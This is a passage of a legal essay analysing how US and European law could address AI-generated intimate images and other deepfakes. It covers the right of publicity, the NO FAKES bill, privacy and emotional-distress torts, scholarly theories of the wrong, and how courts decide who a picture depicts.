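A person can sue under section 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law if her name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice is used "for advertising purposes or for the purposes of trade" without her written consent. Section 50 makes such a use a misdemeanour. A synthetic image can qualify, since the state's highest court held in 2018 that a computer-generated character in a video game may count as a portrait.

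These statutes suit cases like the fake advertisement in which Tom Hanks appeared to recommend a dental plan. They do not suit the case of a man who passes a nude of his colleague round a workplace chat, because he isn't advertising or selling anything. The stranger who posts the bikini edit probably isn't either, and the councillor's opponent is trying to win votes. A website that charges for synthetic nudes comes closer to fitting the statutes' wording, but its owner could argue that a picture people pay to see is an expressive work, not merchandise.

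The office worker would do better in a state whose courts accept any kind of benefit. Minnesota might be one. Its highest court adopted appropriation in *Lake*, the same decision in which it rejected false light. She would have to argue that her colleague benefited from amusement, sexual gratification or his co-workers' attention. The wording of section 652C allows this argument. But under another comment to the section, the defendant must have taken advantage of some value in the plaintiff's name or likeness, such as her reputation, prestige or social standing. If her colleague set out to humiliate her, he could reply that he was attacking her standing rather than taking advantage of it.

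Even a successful claim might bring the office worker little money. Rothman notes that damages can be hard to prove, and that not every state sets a minimum award or makes the defendant pay legal fees. A court could base damages on what the colleague would have had to pay for permission, but she would not have given it at any price.

### Protection for films, drawings and other expressive works

A right to control every use of one's face would allow politicians to stop cartoons and celebrities to stop biographies. California's courts limit such a right with the transformative-use test from *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges, a comedy act whose members had died, and sold the drawing on prints and T-shirts. The California Supreme Court asked whether the likeness was raw material for an original work or "the very sum and substance" of the work.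 It held Saderup liable because his drawing, though skilful, was essentially just a likeness. In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the same court protected a comic book whose half-human, half-worm villains resembled two well-known musicians.

This test was designed for disputes over who may profit from fame, and it works badly for intimate images. Someone who made a realistic nude of a woman would probably fail it, since her likeness is the point of the picture. But a man who put her face into an elaborate pornographic fantasy could argue that he had added far more than Saderup did, even though those additions are what injure her.

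Courts give films even more protection. The film star Olivia de Havilland sued the television network FX over a 2017 drama series in which another actress played her. In *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018), a California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred her claim. It reasoned that a person portrayed in such a work, whether famous or unknown, "does not own history".

These defences can be slow and expensive to establish. In *From Merchandise to Movies*, Sheffner (2026) cites a convicted murderer who sued over a television film about him and lost only after eight years of litigation. Many states exempt expressive works from their publicity statutes so that filmmakers do not have to win a constitutional argument each time. Sheffner is a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, but he writes in a personal capacity.

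### Laws that extend the right to AI replicas

Tennessee rewrote its publicity statute in 2024, after heavy lobbying by the state's music industry. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, covers advertising, but it also makes people liable if they publish someone's voice or likeness, or otherwise make it available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise the use. The second provision does not mention advertising or sales. Even so, someone sued for publishing an AI-generated nude could still argue that the statute's older definition of "likeness", which refers to using an image for commercial purposes, limits the new liability too.

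Illinois chose narrower wording the same year. Its amendment covers a replica that someone distributes in place of, or in competition with, a recording the person would otherwise have made. This protects a singer against an imitation of her voice, but not the office worker, who would never have made the recording.

In July 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a broader federal law in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1: Digital Replicas*. It found existing laws inadequate, although it thought the right of publicity might be "the most apt state law remedy" for unauthorised replicas (quoted in Goodyear). The proposed law would protect everyone, famous or not, and would cover non-commercial uses as well as commercial ones. It would make people liable for distributing a replica, but not for only creating one. Individuals could license their own likeness but not sell the right to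 it outright.

Senators introduced the first Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) bill on the day the report came out. According to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, the version introduced in May 2026 was the fourth in roughly three years, counting a 2023 draft. The Senate Judiciary Committee then amended that version.

The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers recordings and images in which the person did not appear, and those in which she did appear but whose fundamental character has been materially altered. The bill does not require that anyone be deceived, and it expressly rules out a defence based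 on a disclaimer or an AI label.

An individual would be liable for making a replica available to the public if they knew it was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. The person depicted could sue, as could anyone who had acquired, by licence or inheritance, the right to authorise uses of that person's likeness. A parent could sue on a child's behalf, and a record company could sue over a replica of an artist it had under exclusive contract.

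The bill sets minimum damages of $5,000 per work for an individual defendant and $25,000 for most companies. A platform that has made no good-faith effort to meet its duties under the bill could owe up to $750,000 per work. Plaintiffs could instead recover their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, if that total were higher. A winning plaintiff would also recover her legal fees. This may matter more to the office worker than the right's status as property, because it could make a lawyer willing to take her case.

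The bill has exclusions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, but none applies to a replica that depicts "sexually explicit conduct". That phrase comes from a federal criminal statute, where it covers sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area. An image that only shows someone nude might not meet that definition, so its maker could still try to defend it as parody.

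The committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, a summary by the consultancy Cogent Strategies, records that Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns at that stage. On 30 September, Cruz alone blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). That left the bill a proposal, with none of its rights in force.

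Denmark's government proposed a similar right in a 2025 draft amendment to the country's copyright law. The draft would prohibit people from making available to the public realistic, digitally generated imitations of someone's personal characteristics, such as their face or voice, without that person's consent. The right would cover everyone and last until 50 years after death, and the draft gave 31 March 2026 as its starting date. It exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or social criticism. The exemption does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests, so the councillor's opponent might not escape liability by calling the bribe clip satire. Benabou (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private Rights in the Perspective of EU Law*, considers it inappropriate to extend intellectual property to a person's likeness and looks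 instead to European personality rights and data protection.

### Who should control a person's likeness

Goodyear wants American courts to return the right of publicity to its original purpose. Without the commercial-use requirement, the right would protect people's dignity as well as their income, and victims of sexual deepfakes could use it without waiting for Congress. Courts could weigh the harm, the defendant's intent and the value of the speech, since publicity law already contains limits for free expression. Goodyear concedes that earlier scholars who called for a return to protecting dignity had little success.

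Goodyear favours the right of publicity partly because some courts class it as intellectual property, and Section 230 does not shield platforms from intellectual property claims. Under the proposal, judges would therefore treat the right as property when a platform is the defendant, but as a protection for dignity when they decide what counts as an injury. They could do both without contradiction, but people can usually sell their property, and it is harder to explain why they should be able to sell control over their own dignity.

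Rothman thinks such sales are already a serious danger. Tennessee's statute makes the rights in a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness "freely assignable", so a company could acquire them. Young performers, models and student athletes may be especially likely to sign them away. Rothman calls deepfakes made this way "deceptively-authorized", because the rights owner has approved them but the person shown has not knowingly agreed to that use. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), for example, two voice actors said a company had told them their recordings were for research, then sold clones of their voices. A federal court allowed their claims under New York's publicity law to proceed.

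Online terms of service create a similar risk. Rothman points out that X's terms give the company a licence to adapt, modify and transform whatever users upload. The woman in the bikini edit posted the original photograph herself. If her likeness were ordinary property, X could at least argue that she had already licensed the edit.

The U.S. Senate bill deals with some of this. Nobody could transfer the right during the person's lifetime, even through bankruptcy. A licence could last no more than ten years and would have to include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, which X's general terms probably do not. Rothman objected that the 2025 version let a representative sign for someone without consulting them, and the amended 2026 text requires a living adult to sign personally. However, these conditions do not apply to licences under a collective bargaining agreement that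 addresses replicas. Replicas made under a licence could also stay in use on its terms after it expired, so a model who agreed at 19 to sexual replicas of herself might be unable to withdraw them at 30.

Sheffner is concerned that these laws now cover films and songs as well as advertisements. The ELVIS Act exempts expressive works only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use, so a filmmaker has to do a full constitutional analysis to know whether the exemption applies. Rights that last after death could also restrict stories about historical figures. One company that manages such rights lists about 270 clients, including Rosa Parks and Albert Einstein. Sheffner accepts that protecting performers' livelihoods might justify some restrictions, but that reason does not apply to the dead.

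For synthetic intimate images, Rothman's warning is the more serious of the two. A transferable right could leave the depicted woman without a claim because somebody else had consented for her. The other concern is easier to address, since a legislature can regulate a fake nude of an office worker without regulating a film about Einstein. At least 45 states had passed separate laws on deepfake pornography by September 2025, according to Sheffner.

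### What a likeness right covers

The table compares appropriation, in a state that accepts non-commercial benefits, with the NO FAKES bill as the committee amended it.

| Image | Appropriation | NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|
| The unlabelled nude | Possible, if amusement or attention counts as a benefit | Covered if a workplace chat counts as "the public" |
| The labelled nude | The same | The same, because a label is no defence |
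| The unshared nude | Doubtful | Not covered |
| The bikini edit | Possible, on the same condition as the nudes | Probably covered, if the change of clothes alters the photograph's fundamental character |
| The bribe clip | Possible, because the opponent gains politically | Covered, unless it counts as genuine commentary |
| The chance likeness | Probably fails, because the user did not set out to use anyone's identity | Not covered |
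| The satirical drawing | Fails, because free speech law protects it | Not covered, because it is not highly realistic |

This theory improves on defamation most when the nude is labelled as fake. The colleague has used the office worker's face whether or not he admits that the rest is invented, so nobody needs to argue about what viewers inferred.

The unshared nude is a harder case. Property rights can extend to private acts, and copyright owners can sometimes sue over a copy that never leaves the copier's house. A legislature could give people a similar right against anyone who makes a replica of them. Section 652C does not expressly require publication either, though its comments mostly assume some publicity. The NO FAKES bill and the Danish proposal nevertheless limit liability to replicas made available to the public. That limit protects the colleague who keeps the picture to himself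 and may protect him even if he shows it to a few friends.

The bill protects private people less than celebrities when a resemblance is accidental. Someone who publishes a replica is not liable if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the real person either is not publicly recognised or has a likeness with no commercial value. The stranger in the chance likeness would therefore almost certainly lose. A film star in her position could still sue if she could prove that whoever published it knew it was an unauthorised replica of her. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect market value, but the stranger may be just as distressed by the image.

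A likeness right also depends little on what the picture shows. If a travel company generated a picture of the office worker, fully clothed and smiling on a beach, and printed it in a brochure, it would be using her face without permission, just as her colleague did. Under sections 50 and 51 of New York's law, she could sue the travel company but probably not the colleague.

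## Treating the depiction itself as the wrong

The office worker would probably mind her colleague's nude image of her far more than the travel company's brochure, although both use her face without permission. A likeness right does not explain the difference, and defamation explains it only if viewers believe the picture or think less of her because of it. Another explanation is that the colleague may wrong her just by showing other people a realistic picture of her naked, whatever they believe and whether or not he gains from it.

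No general American tort is defined exactly that way. The two closest are public disclosure of private facts and intentional infliction of emotional distress, which Falwell sued Hustler for.

### The private-facts tort

Under section 652D of the Restatement, a person is liable for publicizing a matter concerning someone's private life if the matter would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and is not of legitimate concern to the public. The two women in *Lake* could bring this claim because their shower photograph was real.

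The Restatement describes section 652D as liability for true statements and deals with false ones under defamation and false light. A synthetic nude seems to fit the section's wording, since it is offensive, it concerns sex and the body, and the public has no need to see it. But the software invented the body in the office worker's picture, so viewers learn nothing true about hers.

She may not be able to argue that the colleague misused a private photograph, because the colleague started from a staff photograph that anyone in the office could see. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Emily Laidlaw's point that the manipulated photograph may not be private. Laidlaw makes an exception for the person whose body appears in a face-swapped video, because that footage may have been private. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that courts' reasons for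 upholding laws on real intimate images do not extend to fakes, because those laws deal with confidential pictures, whereas people usually make fakes from photographs that the owner has already posted on social media.

A related privacy tort, intrusion upon seclusion, covers acts such as hiding a camera in someone's bedroom. It does not require publicity, but it fits the unshared nude poorly because the colleague has not entered or looked into any private place.

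### Whether false information can be private

Keren-Paz, who teaches private law at the University of Sheffield, argues that false information can also be private. He draws an analogy with genetics, where one gene can have several variants. If a gene is private, so is every variant of it, including those the person does not carry. Similarly, if the appearance of a woman's naked body is private, every picture that purports to show it invades her privacy, however inaccurate.

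English law already accepts much of this. In *McKennitt v. Ash* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a claim for misuse of private information, the privacy tort, depends on whether the information is private, not on whether it is true. Some scholars doubt that the case settles the point, because it concerned a mix of true and false information.

Another practical reason to let plaintiffs sue in privacy over false information is that they don't have to reveal whether the information is true. Keren-Paz gives the example of a gay teenager from a conservative religious community whom someone threatens to out. If he had to sue in privacy over true information and in defamation over false information, he would have to tell the court, and perhaps his parents, that he is gay in order to choose the right claim. The judge in a privacy claim also doesn't have to decide whether right-thinking people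 would look down on the plaintiff, which was the main difficulty with defamation claims over nudes.

The American scholar Melville Nimmer made a similar point in 1968. He imagined a nude photograph that combined a young woman's face with someone else's body, and wrote that her humiliation "would have nothing to do with truth or falsity". A 14-year-old girl tried this idea in court when she sued a classmate in New Jersey in February 2024, in what Keren-Paz believes was the first civil suit in the United States over an intimate fake. Besides statutory claims, she relied on private facts and intrusion rather than defamation or false light.

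The genetic analogy works well for the unlabelled nude, because people in the chat think they have learned what the office worker looks like undressed. It works less well for the labelled nude, which gives them no information, true or false, about her body. Keren-Paz is less sure about this case and suggests treating a labelled fake as an opinion based on private facts. But such an opinion needs some underlying facts, and a picture everyone knows is invented does not supply them.

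A better argument in the case of the labelled nude is that privacy protects more than information. The legal scholar Danielle Citron calls the relevant interest sexual privacy. Keren-Paz argues that an openly fake nude is degrading because it puts a part of life that people normally keep to themselves into public view. Women suffer most from this because of double standards about sex. On this view, the office worker's complaint is about exposure, which a label does not reduce.

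Under the rules Keren-Paz proposes, liability depends on what a person does with the image. Anyone who distributed an intimate fake of an identifiable person without her consent would be liable, as would the sites that hosted it and the people who viewed it, even if it was labelled as fake. Someone who made a fake only for his own use would not be liable for making it, but he would be strictly liable if it got out, even by mistake. Keren-Paz compares him to the reservoir owner in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), who had to pay when water escaped and flooded his neighbour's mine. The maker might also be liable if the depicted person just found out that the picture existed.

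These rules would cover some political satire, because they extend to drawings as well as realistic pictures. In 2015 a leaflet for a rock concert in Israel showed the right-wing politician Ayelet Shaked half-dressed, with an armband that resembled a swastika. Keren-Paz regards the armband as a vile but fair comment on her politics, and the sexual part as unfair because nothing she had said or done made her sexuality relevant. Mocking a politician over his own sexual conduct might have been fair. A judge applying this test would have to decide which insults were relevant to a politician's record, and American courts are very unlikely to accept that task after *Falwell*.

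### The emotional distress tort

Under section 46 of the Restatement, a plaintiff who sues for emotional distress must prove that the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous, that he intended to cause her severe emotional distress or was reckless about causing it, and that she suffered such distress as a result. She does not have to prove that anything was true or false. *Don't Believe Your Eyes* (2023), a student comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, argues that this is the most powerful tort for victims of sexual deepfakes. Every state recognises it in some form, and plaintiffs have already won cases over real intimate images. One woman won $425,000 from a former boyfriend who had posted her pictures on 23 websites, and another won $6.4 million.

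Conduct is outrageous if it goes beyond anything a civilised community would tolerate. *Don't Believe Your Eyes* concedes that nudity is common in the media, but predicts that courts will regard making and circulating a fake nude of a real person as outrageous. That is probably right in the office worker's case, because her colleague chose to show the image to people she has to face every day. A jury might not find the bikini edit outrageous.

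Defendants will often say they meant no harm. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* bases that finding on a survey of 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a 2017 study of real intimate images, cited in *Don't Believe Your Eyes*, 79% of those who had shared one said they had not meant to hurt the person in it. Neither answer is a complete defence, because someone who shares an image knowing that it will very probably cause severe distress is reckless.

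The case is harder when the man expects the woman never to find out. *Don't Believe Your Eyes* contrasts someone who posts a deepfake for the general public with someone who sends it to a group of the victim's relatives. Only the second is bound to know that it will reach her. The tort therefore favours people who share these images discreetly, even if many more people see them.

The distress must also be severe, which the Restatement defines as more than a reasonable person could be expected to endure. Rana Ayyub would probably meet this requirement, since she went to hospital with heart palpitations and anxiety after the fake video of her spread. *Don't Believe Your Eyes* says that many courts also require evidence of bodily harm, although the Restatement does not. In those courts, most victims would lose the remedy the comment recommends. Even without that rule, the claim of a woman who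 is furious and humiliated but carries on working may fail, although the man who made her picture did exactly what Ayyub's attacker did.

The First Amendment limits the tort further. Under *Falwell*, a public figure must prove actual malice and also show that viewers could take the picture as fact. *Don't Believe Your Eyes* points out that actual malice is easy to prove against the maker of a deepfake. But Hustler knew it had invented the story about Falwell, and it still won. An actress shown in a nude image clearly labelled as fake would therefore probably lose.

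Private plaintiffs face a different limit. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near a soldier's funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers", because they believed God was punishing America for tolerating homosexuality. A jury awarded the soldier's father damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court set the award aside, even though the father was not a public figure, because the signs mainly addressed matters of public concern and the church had protested peacefully on public land.

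The Court contrasted those signs with speech on purely private matters, such as a video of a public employee in sexual acts, from which the public learned nothing about how his employer worked. *Don't Believe Your Eyes* infers that a sexual deepfake would also count as private. The inference is reasonable for the office worker, although the employee in the Court's example was a policeman who had made and sold videos of himself. It is less safe for a politician, because whoever made the picture can say that it comments on her public role.

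The tort is therefore most useful to private people who suffer severe distress that their attackers expected. Its weakness as a model for a statute is that liability depends on how the victim reacts. A statute could instead treat the depiction itself as the wrong and consider the victim's distress only when calculating damages.

### Records, depictions and outrage

*A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (Sobel, 2026) argues that most American statutes on sexual deepfakes already more or less treat the depiction itself as the wrong, although their wording suggests that the problem is deception. The statutes refer to "digital forgeries", "false" images or images "indistinguishable" from authentic recordings. Jacob Noti-Victor's 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, sets out the argument.

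The statutes typically prohibit distributing photorealistic images of an identifiable person. They do not require an intent to deceive or harm, and a disclaimer is no defence. A man can therefore break such a law by sharing a fake nude labelled as fake in a group chat, even if nobody there believes it is real.

Sobel then compares this with the torts based on falsehood, private facts and the use of a person's likeness, and finds that none explains such a law. Sobel wrote in a draft of the article that the typical statute covers material that "neither discloses true facts nor asserts false ones".

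What remains is a kind of appropriation with a limit borrowed from false light. The defendant has used someone's identity without permission, but the law applies only if the use is highly offensive, which in practice means pornographic and realistic. On this account, the statutes punish depictions because they are outrageous. Sobel thinks this is right, because sexual deepfakes cause harm whether or not they convey anything false.

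The next step draws on semiotics, the study of how signs carry meaning, and especially on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. An index is a sign with a real connection to the thing it points to, as a photograph has to the scene in front of the camera. An icon only resembles what it represents, as a drawing does. Sobel argues that photographs and videos record events, whereas deepfakes merely depict them. Publishing a secretly filmed sex video releases a record of something that happened, while publishing a deepfake is, in this respect, closer to publishing a drawing.

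This matters because a good reason for restricting records may not be a good reason for restricting depictions. The law can stop people from circulating a bedroom recording because it reveals what happened there, but the office worker's picture shows something that never happened. Sobel accuses courts of avoiding this problem in earlier cases by treating fictional pictures as factual records. Some of those cases involved "morphed" images, in which someone has altered an innocent photograph of a real child to make it sexual.

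The most difficult comparison is with writing. Suppose the colleague had instead passed round a detailed sexual story about the office worker. It would be just as fictional as the labelled nude and identify her just as clearly, and she might find it just as degrading. Yet American law generally does not punish written sexual fantasies about real people, however disturbing. A statute that covers the picture but not the story needs a reason that does not depend on truth or falsity. Noti-Victor suggests that the realism of a deepfake might supply one, but also warns that such a ban restricts expression because of its content, so a state must be ready to defend it on that basis.

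Sobel's distinction is less clear for nudified pictures than for wholly generated ones. In the office worker's picture, a camera recorded her face, her pose and the room behind her, and only the body is a depiction. If a model had produced the same scene from a text prompt, no part of it would be a record in the same sense. She would have no reason to care which method her colleague used, so the distinction would make a poor test for liability. It is more useful as a warning to drafters not to justify a law on fakes with arguments that apply only to recordings.

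Rothman would organise the law around two other questions: whether the person authorised the deepfake and whether it deceives people. These questions clearly separate a licensed film role from a fraudulent advertisement, but they do not distinguish the labelled nude from a labelled picture of the same woman on a beach, since both are unauthorised and neither deceives anyone.

### Why a person might have a right not to appear this way

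Outrage alone is a weak reason for treating a depiction as a wrong, because people can be outraged by a picture that wrongs nobody. De Ruiter (2021) focuses instead on the depicted person, arguing that whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether that person would object to how they appear, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. The most distinctive wrong, on this account, is using digital data of someone's face or voice to portray them in a way they would object to. De Ruiter considers protection against this a fundamental moral right because people's faces and voices are so closely tied to their identity.

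This theory helps distinguish the picture from the story. In a story, the writer describes the office worker in his own words, and readers remain aware of him. In a realistic picture, she seems to be present and acting for herself, and viewers can keep that impression even when they know it is false. But the theory is very broad. It might also cover the travel brochure or an unflattering documentary, since either could portray her in a way she dislikes. A legislature that wants to cover only intimate images needs a further reason to treat sex and nudity differently.

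Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that many people cannot consistently appeal to that further reason. They accept that adults may sell sexual content of themselves on sites such as OnlyFans, which Räsänen considers inconsistent with judging pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes.

The objection is strong against anyone who thinks fake nudes are bad because nudity is shameful, and it raises the same difficulty that defamation had with stigma. It is weaker against sexual privacy, because a person can think that selling nude photographs is acceptable and still think that nobody else should make that decision for her. The law already treats sex this way, since sex between willing adults is lawful and sex without consent is among the most serious crimes. The privacy argument depends on people caring especially about controlling their sexual exposure, and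 there is some evidence on that.

### Evidence from the public and from victims

Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, ran three studies of how people judge deepfakes. In the main one, a representative sample of American adults rated pornographic deepfake videos made without consent as extremely harmful, and overwhelmingly wanted the makers criminally punished. Labelling these videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrongful. Participants did, however, consider non-pornographic videos substantially less wrongful if they were labelled or did not show discreditable conduct such as illegal drug use.

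This pattern suggests that people see two separate wrongs. The wrong in the bribe clip is mostly deception, so a label would remove much of it and defamation is a suitable remedy. With the nudes, people object to the depiction itself. In a follow-up study, participants judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Kugler and Pace conclude that courts should treat the two the same way under the First Amendment.

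Not every survey finds that people judge deepfakes as harshly as real intimate images. Keren-Paz cites a ten-country study by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, in which people thought distributing real intimate images deserved criminal punishment significantly more than sharing deepfake pornography did, though they still considered distributing deepfakes especially bad. In a national survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales, about 25% either thought it legally and morally acceptable to view, share, create or sell sexual deepfakes without consent, or were neutral, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*. The share who approved must therefore be smaller than 25%.

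Judgements also depend on who is in the picture. PsyPost (2022) reports research in which participants saw deepfake pornography as more harmful and more criminal when the victim was a woman. Men thought it less harmful and less criminal if she was a celebrity, whereas women made no such distinction. The results were the same in a second study with 364 British participants. Jurors asked whether a picture is "outrageous" may have similar attitudes, which is a reason for a statute to specify the content it covers instead of using that word.

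These surveys measure what people condemn, not what victims suffer. People might condemn a labelled fake because it disgusts them, even if it did its subject little damage. Some psychological research suggests that labelled fakes do cause damage. Keren-Paz describes experiments by Daniel Wegner in which the sentence "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" hurt Jeanie's reputation about as much as the sentence saying she did. In a 2025 study by Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker, participants thought worse of a person after satire than after direct criticism. Neither study tested nude images, but both make it plausible that people who know a picture is fake still associate the woman with what it shows.

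Ayyub's account supports the same view, though it is only one case. She could tell that the body in the video was not hers, but she still became ill and began to censor what she posted online. Many of those who harassed her may have believed the video, so her experience does not show how much harm a fake causes when everybody knows it is fake.

*Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions started by victims, perpetrators and bystanders. The replies offered support and moral reflection, but some played down the harm or showed more interest in the technology. People who ask for help on Reddit are not representative of victims, so the study cannot show how many suffer distress severe enough for the emotional distress tort. But it shows that a victim may have to persuade people that she has suffered at all. If a statute defined the depiction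 as a wrong, she would not have to prove this in court.

### Fantasies and pictures that nobody else sees

A nude image that its maker never shares is the hardest case for any theory of harm. Nobody has believed anything false about the office worker or laughed at her, and she does not know the picture exists. Her colleague could say he has done no more than imagine her naked, which he is free to do.

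Carl Öhman calls this problem the "pervert's dilemma". Most people think it is wrong for a man to make a pornographic deepfake of a woman without her consent, but permissible for him to have an ordinary private sexual fantasy about her. Öhman then supposes that she can never find out about the deepfake and that nobody can ever distribute it. Both the deepfake and the fantasy are then private images drawn from what the man has seen of her. It is difficult to name a morally relevant difference between them, yet the deepfake still seems wrong.

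Öhman's solution is to look beyond the two people involved to the practice as a whole. A single secret deepfake may not affect the woman in it, but deepfake pornography depends on men producing and consuming sexual images of women who never agreed, and it helps to reduce women in general to sexual objects. Öhman compares it to a university fraternity paying Black students to pose as slaves at its annual ball. The students agreed and were well paid, but the event was still demeaning because of the history behind it.

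Öhman's argument may be morally sound, but it is an awkward basis for a tort. If the harm falls on women as a group, it is unclear why one woman should receive the damages. A man whose colleague secretly made a fake nude of him would also have a weaker complaint, although he might feel just as violated. The argument better supports a criminal offence or a regulatory duty, because neither needs an individual victim to bring the case.

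McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, reject the comparison with fantasy for a more practical reason. A deepfake is a file that its maker can share, deliberately or by accident, and that a hacker can steal. Öhman's conditions exclude these possibilities, which remain when the file is on a real device. The colleague who keeps the picture on his phone exposes the office worker to a risk that a daydream would not. McGlynn and Toparlak also question why a man's interest in a fantasy should outweigh a woman's sexual autonomy, privacy and dignity.

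Keren-Paz accepts the risk but concludes that it is enough to make a man pay if a picture he made at home for himself gets out. Secretly filming someone crosses a physical boundary, whereas editing her photograph may not. Punishing him for making the picture would also intrude on his own privacy and sexual freedom. Having to pay if it gets out gives him a strong incentive to delete it, but he may have no money to pay, and money will not do much for the office worker once the file has spread.

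Neither argument explains why the picture would be wrong if it were certain never to leak. *Deepfakes at face value* offers an explanation, arguing that people have a legitimate interest in authority over how others may use their image, and that a deepfake can wrong someone by usurping this authority even if it causes no harm. Kirkpatrick contrasts this with earlier accounts, which were based on psychological harm to victims, damage to trust in images and sounds, or injustice in society.

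Wrongs without harm are familiar in law. Someone who walks across his neighbour's field commits trespass even if he damages nothing and the neighbour is away. Someone who is sexually assaulted while unconscious has suffered a grave wrong even before learning of it. But trespass depends on a boundary, and people disagree about whether the office worker's authority extends to an unshared nude on someone else's phone. If it does, defenders of the theory must also explain why it does not extend to a pencil sketch in the phone owner's drawer. The most likely answer is realism, as it was for the comparison with writing.

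The objection that an unseen image harms nobody has less force in civil cases than against criminal offences of making an image. The office worker cannot sue until she learns of the picture, perhaps from the police or from someone who has used her colleague's computer. By then she may be badly distressed, and she will not know whether he has kept other copies. A court could order him to delete the picture without deciding whether she had suffered harm before she knew. A prosecutor, however, can bring a case even if the person shown has never heard of the image.

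### Applying the theories to the test images

The table compares the emotional distress tort, the privacy rules that Keren-Paz proposes, and the typical statute that Sobel describes.

| Image | Emotional distress tort | Keren-Paz's rules | Typical statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unlabelled nude | Strong, if her distress is severe and he knew she would probably find out | Covered | Covered |
| The labelled nude | The same, because she is a private person | Covered, though more tentatively | Covered |
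| The unshared nude | Fails while she is unaware, and doubtful afterwards | Not covered unless it escapes or she learns of it | Not covered if the statute requires distribution |
| The bikini edit | Uncertain, because a jury may not find it outrageous | Depends on whether it counts as intimate | Probably not covered |
| The bribe clip | Possible, if the councillor proves actual malice and severe distress | Not covered, because it is not intimate | Not covered |
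| The chance likeness | Fails, because the user did not know that she existed | Covered, if viewers reasonably take it to show her | Depends on how the statute defines identification |
| The satirical drawing | Fails under *Falwell* | Depends on whether nudity is relevant to the politician's conduct | Not covered, because it is not realistic |

The typical statute gives the most predictable results for the nudes that the colleague shares. Because it requires realism and sexual content, it covers both nudes regardless of what viewers believed or how badly the office worker took it, and it excludes the satirical drawing. The same requirements may leave the woman in the bikini edit without a claim, depending on how much the statute requires the picture to show. Yet the stranger undressed her in public without asking, and she could say, as the office worker can, that he made a decision about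 her body that was hers to make.

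## Defining who is depicted

Under most of these theories, only the person in a picture can sue over it, so the law needs a way to decide who that person is. The nudes clearly show the office worker, because her colleague copied her face from a staff photograph. People might dispute who was depicted if he had cropped out her face, written her name beside somebody else's body, or made a picture that happened to resemble a stranger. Courts have dealt with similar disputes in defamation cases for more than a century.

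### What the audience understands

Under section 564 of the Restatement, a statement concerns the person to whom its audience "correctly, or mistakenly but reasonably" thinks the publisher meant to refer. The publisher doesn't have to name that person, according to *"Of and Concerning" the Plaintiff* in an Arizona legal handbook. A statement can also concern someone the publisher didn't mean to refer to, if a reasonable audience would think he did.

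In *Peck v. Tribune Co.* (1909), the picture and the name in an advertisement were of different people. The Chicago Sunday Tribune printed an advertisement in which a nurse, Mrs. A. Schuman, recommended Duffy's Pure Malt Whisky. The portrait above her name showed another woman, Peck, who was not a nurse and never drank alcohol. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the advertisement was still about Peck, because many people might know her face but not her name, and those who knew both might think she had used an alias. By the same reasoning, a nude image with an office worker's face and an invented name under it is still a picture of that worker.

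In *Peck*, the Court also held that the newspaper was liable even if it had printed the wrong portrait by mistake. That part of the ruling is mostly obsolete, since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) ended strict liability for defamation in most American cases.

The English case *Hulton & Co. v. Jones* (1909) concerned an invented character whose name matched a real person's by accident. A Sunday Chronicle article about a French seaside resort made defamatory remarks about the character, "Artemus Jones". A real Artemus Jones had once written for the same newspaper, and people who knew him testified that they thought the article was about him. The House of Lords upheld his award of £1,750. Lord Loreburn explained that a publisher could not escape liability by showing that he "intended in his own breast not to defame".

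The trial judge in *Hulton* told the jury to find for the newspaper if sensible readers would take Jones to be imaginary. By the same reasoning, if a generated picture happens to resemble a real woman but everyone who sees it assumes that the software made her up, the picture is not about any real person, however close the resemblance.

An audience can recognise someone whose name and face are not shown. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), decided by the California Court of Appeal, the plaintiff was a psychologist who ran nude group therapy. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell attended a session after promising not to write about it, then published a novel in which a "Dr. Simon Herford" led a very similar one. Herford did not share Bindrim's name or appearance, but Bindrim had taped the real sessions, and the novel followed them so closely that someone who had been there could reasonably recognise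 him. *Stranger Than Fiction* (Goodale, 1980) reported that some publishing lawyers thought the decision had put much of American fiction at risk. By the same reasoning, an office worker's desk, jewellery and neighbours could identify her in an image even if software had changed her face.

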